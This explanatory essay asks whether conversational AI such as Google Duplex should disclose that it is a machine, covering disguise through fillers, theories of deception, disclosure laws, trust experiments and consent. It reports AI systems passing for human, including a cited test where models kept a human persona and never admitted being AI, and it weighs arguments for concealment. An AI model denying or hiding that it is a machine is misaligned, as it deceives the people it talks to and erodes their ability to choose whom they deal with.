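# Should conversational AI say that it is a machine? Disguise, disclosure and explanation

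## What happened with Google Duplex, and what choice did it expose?

Google Duplex is an AI system that phones businesses on a customer's behalf and talks with whoever answers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it on May 8, 2018, at I/O, the company's yearly conference for software developers. He played recordings of two calls, one to a hair salon for an appointment and one to a restaurant about a table. The voice sounded human, hesitated and said "um", and the people who answered treated the caller as an ordinary customer. According to the dialogue printed in Scientific American, the salon had nothing free at noon and offered 1:15, so the system asked for something "between 10 A.M. and, uh, 12 P.M." and got a 10 o'clock appointment.

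Duplex is an example of conversational AI, which means systems that talk or write with people in ordinary language, such as the chatbot on a shop's website. The deployer is the company, public body or person that uses such a system with other people. Deployers of older telephone machines had little to decide about honesty, since nobody mistakes "press one for billing" for a person. People could easily mistake Duplex for a person, so its deployer had to choose whether to let them. A system that passes for human may get more patience and more bookings, but only by deceiving people, while some people will hang up on one that honestly says it is a machine.

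### How Duplex worked

Google's engineers built Duplex to do narrow jobs, such as reserving a table, booking a haircut or asking about holiday opening hours. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, the company's account on the day of the demonstration, attributed much of its success to these "closed domains", which were narrow enough for the builders to explore thoroughly. Duplex could not hold a conversation outside the jobs on which Google had trained it.

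Even a narrow task is hard over the telephone. People speak faster and less clearly to each other than to a machine, and they correct themselves mid-sentence and leave words out. "Ok for 4" can mean four guests or four o'clock, and the words that show which is meant may have come several sentences earlier.

Duplex handled each turn of the conversation in three steps. First, speech recognition software converted the sound on the line into text. Second, a recurrent neural network produced the reply. This kind of network processes a sequence piece by piece and keeps a memory of what came earlier, which suits it to dialogue. Google had trained it on anonymised phone conversations. Its inputs were the recognised text, features of the audio, the history of the call and details of the task, such as the service wanted and the time of day. Each kind of task had its own model for understanding, but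 all the models were trained on the same set of conversations. Third, a speech synthesiser read the reply aloud. It combined an engine that joins stored units of speech with one that generates new sound using Tacotron and WaveNet, two of Google's neural networks.

The engineers deliberately added the "ums" at this last stage. They inserted one where the synthesiser joined two very different units of sound, or where the system needed a moment to process, so that the listener heard a caller thinking rather than a dead line. In Google's user studies, conversations with these hesitations seemed more familiar and natural. People expect an immediate answer after a simple "hello?", so Duplex switched to faster, less certain models and could respond in under a tenth of a second. In extreme cases it did not wait for the recurrent network at all. After a complex sentence, the engineers sometimes added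 delay because an instant reply felt less natural.

It is not obvious whether Duplex's fillers were a trick, because they helped people follow the call but also kept some of them from hanging up on a machine. Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* explained that "so" warns a listener that information is coming, and "umm" gives a little extra time to get ready for it. Scott Huffman, the vice president in charge of engineering for the Google Assistant, gave another reason in interviews that summer, which the technology news site VentureBeat reported. He said that people in Google's tests were more likely to hang up without the fillers, because the exchange began to feel artificial.

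Duplex monitored its own calls and signalled a human operator to take over when it could not complete a task, such as scheduling an unusually complicated appointment. Operators also sat in on calls whenever Google trained the system for a new kind of job, and steered it in real time until it performed well enough to work alone.

### The criticism and the promise

The audience at I/O cheered the demonstration, but the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" and wrote that "Silicon Valley is ethically lost, rudderless and has not learned a thing" (reprinted in Fortune, 2018). She objected that the Assistant had not disclosed that it was a bot and that Google had added hesitation sounds to mislead the person on the other end of the call. Speech Technology's *Google’s Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* reported that other critics also objected to the sounds, using the phrase "deception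 by design".

It is hard to tell how far the receptionists were fooled. Scientific American's writer thought they clearly did not know they were talking to a machine, and the recordings do sound that way. Leviathan and Matias described the examples as conversations between a fully automatic system and real businesses. But Google chose the recordings, and Speech Technology's columnist wondered whether someone had scripted or edited them. Later that May, BloombergQuint's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded* reported that Google still had not said whether the businesses knew a machine was calling. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how often such a caller passes for human, though it does show that Google considered passing for human an achievement.

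Google responded on May 10, two days after the demonstration. A spokesperson said the company was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in" and would make sure the system was "appropriately identified", and described the recordings as an early technology demo. Google did not say how the disclosure would work, as BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* pointed out. Executives then assured staff that the Duplex team had been thinking about disclosure since long before the conference.

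The original announcement supports that only in part. Leviathan and Matias did call transparency a key part of a good experience, but they wanted to make "the intent of the call" clear to businesses. A restaurant can know why someone is phoning without knowing that the caller is a machine. Google seems to have begun by promising to make the purpose of the call clear, and the outcry led it to promise to identify the caller as a machine.

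In June Google published a video in which Duplex identifies itself, as the company had promised. The caller says, "I'm the Google Assistant calling to make a reservation for a client", and then adds that the call is automated and that Google will record it.

### When the caller really was human

In November 2018 Google began offering Duplex to a small group of Pixel phone owners. VentureBeat's reporters found the feature on their review phones, booked a table at Cafe Prague in San Francisco and filmed the call from the restaurant's side. The caller wanted "to make a reservation for a client" and said, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded." It did not mention an assistant or an automated call. The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018) compared this call with the June video and concluded at first that Duplex had never identified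 itself as a robot.

Both outlets then had to update their stories because the caller was a person. Google was using human operators for some Duplex calls as a baseline. It said that its automated calls disclosed that they were automated, while its human callers mentioned only Google and the recording. The episode shows how little Google's promise helped listeners, though not that Google broke it. The Verge's writer, who had heard Google's own test calls, could hardly tell the human caller from the automated ones, even by the pauses. A rule that machines identify themselves and people do not helps only listeners who know the rule, and a waiter answering the phone during dinner had no reason to know it.

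*Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*, published in The New York Times the following spring (2019), describes a call answered by Jimmy Tran, a waiter at the Lao Thai Kitchen in Albany, California. The display identified the caller as "Google Assistant", and Tran asked the man, who had an Irish accent, whether he was a robot. The man laughed and truthfully said no; he worked in a call centre. Google told the newspaper that a human began about 25 percent of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15 percent of the rest, so a machine handled about 64 percent of calls from start to finish (0.75 × 0.85). People made three of the reporters' four successful bookings, a larger share than Google's figures would suggest, but four calls in one small city are weak evidence. Google said that it was being cautious and used people when, for example, it was unsure whether a restaurant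 took reservations. Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* later put the automated share at 99 percent.

The newspaper's one fully automated booking, at Bowl'd Korean Rice Bar, showed that a machine can keep its human manner after it has said what it is. The system introduced itself as Google's automated booking service, then paused and said "um" as it had in the demonstration. It repeated the date and the size of the party, and when the manager, Jin Park, asked whether there would be children, it replied that it was booking for a client and was not too sure. "It's like a real person talking," Park said afterwards. The restaurants knew in advance that the reporters were testing Duplex, so Park's goodwill doesn't show how an unprepared manager would react.

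### How the calls begin in 2026

Google wrote on November 20, 2026 that Duplex technology had worked behind the scenes in many of its products since 2018. That month the company built it into Tasks in Gemini, the errand service of its AI assistant. The system no longer relies on narrow training. By 2022 a general language model, LaMDA, was taking part in live calls, and the current system can work from a written description of the job, including the alternatives the customer would accept, according to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026). Gemini cannot pay a deposit, and if the restaurant asks for something outside the description, it ends the call and reports back.

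Google's assistant now discloses that it is automated at the start of a call. According to GeekRadar, it tells a restaurant that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026) describes the opening as saying that an automated system is calling from Google. An experimental version that Google released on its Pixel 11 phones in September discloses more. *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026), citing Google's support page, reports that Gemini identifies itself as an AI assistant, names the user it is calling for and mentions the recording. Gemini also announces if the user decides to take over the call.

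Google also phones businesses for its own purposes, such as checking opening hours for its maps. In the spring of 2026, Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls* told business owners that they would hear that the call came from Google and why. In one sample opening, the caller says that it wants to update the business's hours and calls itself "an automated service". Many of the samples dated from the pandemic, and Google had replaced them by August, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Business Profiles Protect From Fraudulent Calls and Texts Updated* (2026) noted. Owners who do not want automated calls can change a setting or, Google advises, tell the caller to stop. The second option depends on disclosure, because a receptionist who believes that she is talking to a customer has no reason to ask Google to stop calling.

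Disclosure has caused problems for at least one of Google's competitors. Meta tested a similar service with its Muse AI, and businesses began hanging up when they realised what was calling, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). Meta then tried using human contractors for some of the calls, but the plan failed because of privacy concerns and problems with call-centre operators. TechSpot didn't say how many businesses hung up, and it would take an experiment to tell whether they objected to talking with any machine, mistook the call for a sales robot, or found this particular machine tiresome.

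### The deployer's options

These calls cover most of a deployer's options. *Concealment* means not saying that the system is an AI, so people may assume it is human. *Disguise* means also designing the system to pass as human, perhaps with a human name or hesitation sounds. *Identity disclosure* means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. To this, a deployer can add *purpose disclosure*, which means telling people what it has set the AI to achieve with them and for whom, or an *explanation* of how or why the system reached a decision or took an action. Here is how one booking call might open under each.

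| Option | Opening line |
|---|---|
| Concealment | "Hello. I would like a table for two on Friday at seven." |
| Disguise | "Hi, it's, um, Laura. Could I get a table for two on Friday at, uh, seven?" |
| Identity disclosure | "Hello. I am an AI system, and I would like a table for two on Friday at seven." |
| Identity and purpose disclosure | "Hello. I am an AI system. Ms Ortiz wants me to book her a table for two on Friday, at seven or half past." |
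| Identity disclosure with an explanation | "Hello. I am an AI system, and I would like a table for two on Friday at seven. I am phoning because you take no bookings online." |

The first line would fool few people in a flat synthetic voice, but in Duplex's voice it would mislead a receptionist about as well as the second. The demonstration of May 2018 counts as disguise because the callers used hesitation sounds and never said what they were. Google's engineers could fairly reply that they added the sounds for the listener's comfort. But sounds added for comfort can still disguise the caller, and the call to Bowl'd shows that the engineers could have provided the comfort without the disguise.

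Disclosing the purpose of a booking call seems to put the caller at almost no disadvantage, because the purpose is plain from the call's second sentence. It can still reveal something useful to the other side. A restaurant that knows Ms Ortiz would accept half past seven has no reason to squeeze her in at seven. Gemini's users face a small version of this problem when they write their instructions, and the app shows them what it intends to share before it calls. Stating the purpose frankly could put the deployer at a much greater disadvantage when the caller wants to sell something or negotiate a lower price.

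There are moral objections to the first two lines, and in some places the law restricts them. A deployer will also want to know how each line affects the listener, especially whether they will keep trusting the caller and cooperating with it.

### Trust, cooperation and a game that measures them

Trust is the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another's actions, expecting a good outcome. A restaurant trusts a caller in this sense when it holds a table without a deposit, because it loses that table's income for the evening if nobody comes.

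Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches how reliable and benign the system actually is. In the summer of 2018 Google said that Duplex completed four out of five tasks fully automatically. A receptionist who knew that figure would sensibly take the booking and read the date back. Hanging up would show too little trust, and writing down whatever the system said without checking would show too much. Disguise makes calibration hard even when the caller is competent, because the receptionist relies on her experience of human customers, which doesn't help her predict the mistakes a machine is likely to make.

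People cooperate when they act for a joint benefit even though they could gain, or avoid a risk, by not doing so. Trust is an attitude, and people can cooperate without it or have it and still not cooperate. A manager may distrust the voice on the line but take the booking because Friday is empty. Another may trust it completely but be too busy to talk. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure cooperation they need a situation in which cooperating means giving up a gain or taking a risk.

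The prisoner's dilemma is the standard one. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect, and they earn points that an experimenter can exchange for money:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 3, partner 3 | you 0, partner 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, partner 0 | you 1, partner 1 |

A restaurant and its customer can get into roughly this position. They cooperate when the restaurant keeps the table free and the customer turns up. The customer defects by reserving at several restaurants and deciding on the night, and the restaurant defects by promising the same table to two parties. Google evidently foresaw that customers might be tempted to make extra bookings. VentureBeat found that in 2018 Google allowed Duplex users one cancellation per restaurant per day and temporarily blocked anyone who cancelled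 too many bookings in a row.

Suppose the two play only once. Defecting earns you 5 points instead of 3 if your partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner defects. You do better by defecting either way, and so does your partner, so two players who reason like this end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

Repetition changes the reasoning, because a choice in one round can affect how the partner plays in later ones. Suppose you play ten rounds against a partner who cooperates until you defect and then defects for good. If you cooperate throughout, you earn 30 points. If you defect from the start, you earn 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, 14 in all. In a round that both players know is the last, however, defecting can't affect later play. Experimenters can avoid this problem by hiding the number of rounds or leaving it to chance. Let *p* be the probability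 that another round follows. Against the same partner, permanent cooperation then earns 3/(1 − *p*) on average and immediate defection earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so cooperation earns at least as much whenever *p* is one half or more. Whether a player cooperates in such a game depends largely on what she expects of her partner, and believing that the partner is a machine can change that expectation.

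The game suits research on disclosure because every choice means giving something up, so a player cannot merely profess goodwill. The share of rounds in which people cooperate gives researchers a single number to compare between groups, and repeated rounds show whether cooperation grows, collapses or recovers after a betrayal. The basic game has no conversation, which is a serious omission for anyone interested in a caller like Duplex, and people running a restaurant don't see their payoffs set out in a table. But the experimenter can have the same program play every participant in the same way and change only what she tells them about it, which means that she, too, has to deceive some of them. If those who believe they face a machine cooperate less than those who believe they face a person, the program's play cannot be the reason. This drop in cooperation, caused by the belief that one's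 partner is a machine, is the *machine penalty*.

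## Is it wrong to let people think that a machine is human?

Deployers have a motive to hide that a caller is a machine, because a caller that passes for human avoids the machine penalty. Most people would call hiding this deceitful, but that word covers several different acts, and a call like the ones Google played in 2018 involves only some of them.

### Lying, misleading and keeping silent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to someone else with the intention that they believe it. Under this definition, a man who fakes a limp or wears a police uniform without being an officer may fool people, but he has not lied to them because he has made no statement. The same is true of someone who keeps quiet.

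On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, while knowing or believing that it is false. A person can do this with a true statement or without saying anything. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an academic books a restaurant table as "Dr." so that the staff will think he is a physician and therefore probably richer. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception has to succeed, so a disguise that fools nobody is not deception.

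The caller in Google's demonstration didn't lie about what it was, because it asked for an appointment and never said it was a person. If a receptionist had asked "Are you a real person?" and heard "yes", whoever set the system up to say that would have been lying. People can lie through a machine, as a customer does by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine.

Hesitation sounds such as a synthetic "um", however, resemble faking an accent while telling the truth, which the encyclopedia counts as a way of deceiving. Google's defenders could raise two doubts. First, the receptionist assumed a person was calling as soon as she picked up the phone, so the "um" did not create her mistake. But many philosophers have widened the definition of deception to include maintaining a false belief that the other person would otherwise have given up. The remark by Google's Scott Huffman that people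 hung up more often without the fillers suggests that the sounds had this effect. Second, the engineers said that they wanted the calls to feel natural, so they may not have intended to deceive anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident. But once critics had pointed out the effect, a deployer who kept the sounds and still did not disclose that the caller was a machine could hardly call the deception accidental.

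Philosophers disagree about whether silence alone can deceive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 account the encyclopedia discusses, thought that people can deceive "by omission", by letting someone acquire or keep a false belief. Others object that hiding a truth only keeps someone ignorant, and that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. This objection helps Duplex's deployer less than it seems to, because a receptionist who hears its voice thinks the caller is a person. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* likewise counts withholding information as deception when the other person is "misled into drawing a false conclusion". So a system with a human-sounding voice deceives people if it doesn't say it is a machine, though one with a flat synthetic voice might not, because people ordinarily assume that a human-sounding voice on the telephone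 belongs to a person. If they stopped assuming this, the same silence would only leave them uncertain.

These definitions assume a deceiver with beliefs and intentions, and a booking system may have neither. *Robot Betrayal* (2020), by the philosopher John Danaher, offers a definition that doesn't require them. In his account, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people attach to such signals, and this serves an ulterior end of the robot or a third party. Duplex's "um" fits because people take the sound to mean that a person is thinking, and it helped keep listeners on the line for Google and its customer.

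### A curtain and a red flag

Two proposals tried to rule this out long before Duplex. In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences, who drafted five rules for those who design, sell and use robots. The rules later appeared in a journal as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). The fourth rule forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". The drafters were thinking chiefly of robot toys and companions, whose makers might claim that a toy had needs and charge its attached owner for them. In their commentary, they added that a robot's owner, and anyone else who deals with it, should have some way to learn its true nature and perhaps also what its makers built it to do. They called this being able to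 "lift the curtain", after *The Wizard of Oz*, and admitted that the fourth rule had been the hardest to word.

Letting people find out that a system is a machine requires less of a deployer than announcing it. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) argued for a law that would require the announcement. He took his title from a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Under Walsh's law, designers would have to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The automated call to Bowl'd met the second requirement because it announced itself, but whether it met the first is debatable, since it then said "um".

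Walsh worried that a machine might impersonate someone we trust, that we might have accidents because we credit it with abilities it lacks, and that we might grow attached to it or even fall in love with it. He compared his proposal with a Californian law of 2004 that requires toy guns on public display to be clear or brightly painted, so that police officers don't mistake them for real ones. He acknowledged that a machine that passes for human might make interactive fiction more engaging and, more controversially, might be a better companion for old people. He also acknowledged that the red flag law had restricted vehicles more than safety required, which benefited the railways. Parliament repealed that law after three decades, and Walsh thought that society might one day repeal a disclosure law too, once people had got used to the machines.

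### Choosing whom to deal with

According to the argument from autonomy, people are entitled to decide whom they deal with and on what terms, and they cannot do so without knowing the facts that would reasonably affect their decision. If one of those facts is that the caller is a machine, a deployer who hides it makes part of the decision for them. Walsh imagined a telephone announcement that would tell people they were about to interact with an AI bot and let them press 1 for a real person instead.

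People who defend hiding that an AI is a machine will argue that others are not entitled to know. They cannot say that nobody cares, because then they would gain nothing by hiding it. But people care about many things that are none of their business, as a landlord may care about a tenant's religion. The fact that a receptionist would behave differently if she knew she was talking to a machine is therefore not enough to show that she is entitled to know.

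A restaurant worker taking a booking by phone has legitimate reasons to want to know whether the caller is a machine. A machine makes different mistakes from a person, so it may be worth reading the date back to it. It can also phone every restaurant in town within a minute and hold a table at each. Walsh's example was online poker. Most sites already ban bots, which never tire and calculate the odds exactly, and he suspected that most players would want to know if an opponent was not human. He also pointed out that someone who sends a bot to negotiate the price of a car would want it to know whether it faced a person or the dealer's bot. The argument from autonomy is hard to answer in these cases, because knowing that the other party is a machine would affect how a sensible person acts. It is much weaker when a caller only wants to know whether a shop is open.

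In *Human bias burdens bots*, the journalist Sedeer el-Showk (2019) quotes Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute. Mittelstadt hoped for a right to know that one is dealing with a machine, by default in most situations and at the very least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also saw that such a right would be hard to limit. If people have a right to know that a machine is talking to them, a defendant may ask whether a machine scored his risk for the judge, and a patient may ask whether one contributed to her diagnosis.

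### The person who never chose the product

The customer who has a machine phone to book a table has chosen to use it. The receptionist hasn't, and the customer cannot agree on her behalf. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions that speaking machines create with stage magic. People at a magic show have bought a ticket for an illusion and can enjoy wondering how the magician does it. The receptionist doesn't know that there is an illusion. She waits through the pauses and suggests other times, partly because she thinks that the person on the line will be grateful. On this argument, getting her courtesy through a false impression means using her, even if she never finds out and loses nothing.

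Danaher suggests asking whose motives any deceptive robot serves. He calls this the Cyrano question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian, and Roxane falls in love with a man who does not exist. A booking call serves the customer and Google, but also the restaurant, which fills a table. Defenders of hiding the machine can argue that restaurants routinely take calls from strangers, and want a reservation and somebody who turns up. If a restaurant gets both, it is not obvious what it has lost.

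Other kinds of deception are worse than letting people think that a machine is human. Danaher borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a sale, which carry few obligations, and thick ones, such as friendship and family, which carry duties of loyalty. He argues that people can have thick relations with robots, and that a companion robot that looks away while filming its owner with a hidden camera betrays her. A one-minute booking call is a very thin relation. Danaher still thinks that hiding a capacity behind a misleading signal needs to be justified by some greater good.

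The roboticist Ronald Arkin asked in Technology and Society in 2018 whether people have a fundamental right not to be deceived by robots. Kant's ethics suggests that they do. Someone who judges acts by their consequences could approve of a rescue robot that deceives a panicking person to keep him alive, but a strict follower of Kant would not. We can judge a machine that says "um" on a booking call without settling that dispute, because nobody's life depends on the deception.

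### Manipulation on a large scale

In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass for human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted to outlaw making them or passing them on. He also wanted manufacturers to build in watermarks, like the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes, and severe penalties for anyone who removed them.

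Danaher tried to set out the reasoning step by step on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. People naturally trust anything that behaves like a person. Large companies and other powerful bodies control the technology for making counterfeit people, so they can exploit this trust to manipulate and misinform. Telling real people from counterfeit ones becomes so tiring that many stop trying and become passive. Democracy needs active, well-informed citizens, so counterfeit people threaten democracy and freedom, and anything that does so ought to be illegal.

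There is good evidence for the part about exploiting trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a test of commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were instructed to keep up a human persona, as a romance swindler would want. The researchers gave each model five challenges, twenty times each. Some were plain questions such as "Are you a bot?", and one told the model that deceiving people with AI was unethical and it should admit what it was. No model admitted to being a machine in any of the 300 attempts. Software can also court many more people at once than a human swindler can.

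Some objections to Dennett are weak. Several readers accused him of inconsistency because he had long argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can usefully predict its behaviour by supposing that it does, and by that standard a good enough counterfeit might be real. But Dennett could hold that a machine has beliefs without holding that it is a person, as Danaher and the philosopher David Wallace both replied. Danaher also suspected that educated people fear AI partly because it erodes their own advantages, which may be true but doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. A better objection, from the philosopher Eric Schliesser, is that democracy depends on the consent of the governed whether or not they are well informed.

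Danaher himself raises the most important objection. He doubts that the threat to freedom comes mainly from AI's resemblance to people, since many kinds of AI can threaten it. If he is right, disclosure removes only part of the danger, because a machine can say what it is and still manipulate people. Dennett's argument also barely applies to any single restaurant booking, which doesn't manipulate anyone's politics. It is better understood as an argument about whether machines should generally be allowed to pass for human. If they are, a swindler's machine does nothing unusual until the money is gone. A ban would make the pretence itself an offence, which could be acted on before anyone lost money.

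### Confidence that a voice is human

Dennett's comparison with forged money suggests a different harm, which does apply to restaurant bookings. A baker who takes a forged note and spends it the next day has lost nothing, but forgery damages money in general once people hear about it and start checking every note. Similarly, a deployer whose machine passes for human gets all the benefit, while everyone who uses a telephone shares the loss of confidence.

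At present most people have this confidence. *Who are you?* (2026), which tested digital imitations of particular people on judges who were looking for the impostor, says that people in ordinary, inattentive conversation assume that others are who they claim to be. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that people who constantly risk meeting machines they cannot detect may become suspicious by default, which takes continual mental effort.

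That suspicion also harms real people. When Jimmy Tran asked his Irish caller whether he was a robot, the man laughed, but a worried grandson phoning from a strange number might not. *FEND* (2026) describes software that lets an automated caller work out what has answered its call. The paper treats mistaking a person for a machine as a moral error as well as a technical one, because the system may then talk over the person or hang up. Detection is also no substitute for disclosure, because an operator who wants to avoid detection can easily change the pacing of the machine's speech.

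A disclosure rule helps people trust that an ordinary voice is human, even if swindlers ignore the rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 callers with human-sounding voices phone a restaurant, of whom 60 are people, 38 are honest machines and 2 are machines run by swindlers. If no machine identifies itself, each caller has a 60 percent chance of being human. If the honest machines identify themselves, 60 of the 62 remaining callers are human, so the chance rises to 97 percent, and the receptionist can go on assuming that an ordinary voice is a person's. Her risk with each unannounced caller does rise slightly, because the same 2 swindlers' machines now make up about 3 percent of that smaller group instead of 2 percent.

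Danaher mentions a complication from the history of coinage. Forgers who used cheap metal damaged trust in money, but coins that were forgeries only because someone other than the sovereign made them did not always damage it. Rulers punished the makers of these coins for encroaching on royal power. Perhaps a machine that makes bookings as reliably as a person resembles a forged coin of good silver. It would leave people's trust in bookings intact but still undermine their confidence that a person is there. That confidence matters more to someone with a lonely job than to an accountant.

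### What can be said for hiding

A person who phones a restaurant to book a table may be drunk, reading from a script, or planning to review the place for a newspaper, and nobody thinks they have to say so. If people have no general duty to volunteer what they are, whoever deploys a machine might owe the people it talks to only an honest answer when they ask.

Gausen and colleagues develop a version of this position in which an AI system should say plainly that it is an AI whenever somebody asks directly. It may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because a machine can play that role, but never to "Are you a human?" They also leave room for other forms of disclosure. The rule doesn't interrupt people who have chosen to role-play with a chatbot, and it works on the telephone, where there is no screen to show a label. But models don't yet follow it reliably. Across some 7,000 text tests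 and 42,000 voice tests, they often disclosed under ordinary instructions, considerably less often when told to play a human character, and hardly ever when told to deny being AI.

Even if a machine always answered honestly when asked whether it was human, this would protect only people who already suspect something, and there will be fewer of them as the disguise improves. In 2015 Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer and got the reply, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." The joke was harmless because Siri fooled hardly anyone. The receptionists who took Duplex's calls, however, had no reason to ask. A machine that answers honestly when asked doesn't lie, but it may already have been deceiving the other person for several minutes.

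A more interesting defence is that people's reaction to machines is a prejudice that harms them as well. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), found that people cooperated less with a partner they took for a bot, although the bots were better than people at sustaining cooperation. Players who cooperated more also tended to earn more. A deployer could therefore say that its disguise saves people from their own mistake. But the disguise works by making them believe, mistakenly, that the machine is human. People would also have to trust the deployer's judgement that their caution is a prejudice, and the deployer profits if they do. That caution may be sensible when a machine phones to sell insurance, even if it loses money in a laboratory game.

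*Who are you?* would generally require disclosure and consent but leaves room for undisclosed impersonation in narrow, low-stakes cases, and a short booking call looks like one. Small deceptions are common in social life. Danaher reports an example from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who argue that robots will sometimes need to deceive people. A friend asks what you thought of his poem, and you say that he must have put a lot of work into it. That spares the friend's feelings, though, whereas the "um" spares the caller from being hung up on. Low stakes make the disguise a smaller wrong, but they also remove most of the reason for it, since a customer whose call fails can book online or phone the restaurant herself.

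### The comparison with blind auditions

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues make hiding a machine's identity look much better by comparing it to blind orchestra auditions. Major orchestras began to have musicians audition out of the jury's sight, chiefly so that jurors could not favour men. This reduced discrimination and helped the orchestras hire better players whom a prejudiced jury would have rejected. If people will agree to hire musicians without seeing them, they might also agree not to know whether they are dealing with a machine, in return for better cooperation.

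The researchers acknowledge a limit to the comparison with blind auditions. A blind audition is both fairer and more efficient. Nobody owes a machine fairness, so efficiency is the only reason to hide that it is a machine, and respect and dignity may be reasons not to.

The jurors also form no false belief about who is playing, because they can see the screen and know that they don't know. In the encyclopedia's terms, the screen keeps them in the dark, with their agreement, while a disguised caller makes the listener believe something false. A closer parallel to Duplex would be an audition with no screen, at which a woman had to dress as a man to get a hearing. We might well admire her for it because of the injustice she faced, but a booking system faces no injustice.

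The orchestra also puts up the screen itself, so the people who might be prejudiced, or at least their employer, are choosing to correct their own judgement. With a disguised machine, the caller decides that the listener's judgement needs correcting. The screen also hides traits that are irrelevant to how well a person plays the cello, but whether something is a machine sometimes affects how to deal with it.

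An operator could conceal whether a telephone caller is a person or a machine without deceiving anyone, by telling every business that the caller may be either and that it will not say which. Businesses could still refuse such calls. The experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues does not show whether this would preserve any cooperation, because they told every participant either that the partner was human or that it was a bot, never that it could be either.

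### Asking permission to deceive

Deception can be acceptable when people have agreed to it, as poker players agree to be bluffed. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues hold that the people who deal with machines must choose whether to let them hide what they are. But they recognize that a machine can't ask permission to pretend to be human without revealing that it is a machine. People therefore can't give permission at the start of each call. They would have to agree beforehand to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances without asking again.

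Such an agreement is valid only if the person knows roughly what she is consenting to, which here means knowing that some of the voices she will hear on the telephone belong to machines. But once she knows this, she no longer simply believes that a caller is human, and the disguise becomes less effective.

Suppose a restaurant would hold a table without a deposit for 80 percent of the callers it knows to be human and 60 percent of those it knows to be machines. A quarter of its callers are machines. If they all identify themselves, the restaurant holds tables for 75 percent of callers overall (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60). Now suppose the restaurant has agreed to let machines hide what they are, and remembers agreeing. It can't tell the callers apart, so it treats them all alike. If it averages the two rates by each group's share of callers, every caller has a 75 percent chance of getting a table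 without a deposit. That is 15 percentage points more for machines and 5 fewer for people, but the overall rate is still 75 percent because there are three times as many people.

| | Human callers | Machine callers | All callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines identify themselves | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Machines hide, and the restaurant knows that some do | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Machines hide, and the restaurant thinks every caller is human | 80% | 80% | 80% |

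Real people may not weigh the odds so exactly. Some would treat every voice as human, which would leave a net gain, and some would become suspicious of everybody, which would make things worse than disclosure would. But in this example, hiding brings its full benefit only in the bottom row, where the restaurant has either never agreed to anything or has forgotten that it did. A clause in a telephone contract that nobody reads would produce that result, but it would be poor evidence of consent.

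A person must also be able to refuse. A policy approved by a parliament or a referendum can be legitimate without everyone's consent, but it would bind even those who voted against it. An opt-in register would come closer to real consent. Restaurant owners could list their businesses as accepting unannounced machines, deployers could check the list before each call, and everyone else would hear an announcement. But the waiter who answers the phone isn't the person who signed the register. An employer may decide on the staff's behalf to accept recorded calls, and would normally tell them. Staff who are told about the machines are in the situation described in the middle row of the table, but an employer who doesn't tell them is helping to deceive them.

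Finally, people who have given permission to be deceived should be able to withdraw it, which is difficult if they never learn when a deployer has used it. They can't tell, for example, whether the machines still only book restaurants or have begun selling insurance. So a policy of permitted deception would need at least some way of telling people afterwards.

### Telling people afterwards

Virginia Dignum, who led the Social and Ethical Artificial Intelligence group at Umeå University in Sweden, suggested something similar in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*. She thought people should have the option to know after they have dealt with a bot, but she did not think that everyone would always want to know at the time. If she phones customer service with a simple question, she said, "I just want to get my answer." Her example is an easy one because she has chosen to make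 the call and can ask what she likes, while the receptionist did not choose to be called or who would call.

Disclosure after a call does some good because it corrects the false belief before the person relies on it again. It also lets her complain, refuse future calls, or tell a regulator if a deployer has acted improperly. An option to find out is less useful than it sounds, because only someone who suspected a machine would use it. Sending every business a text message after every call would solve this problem.

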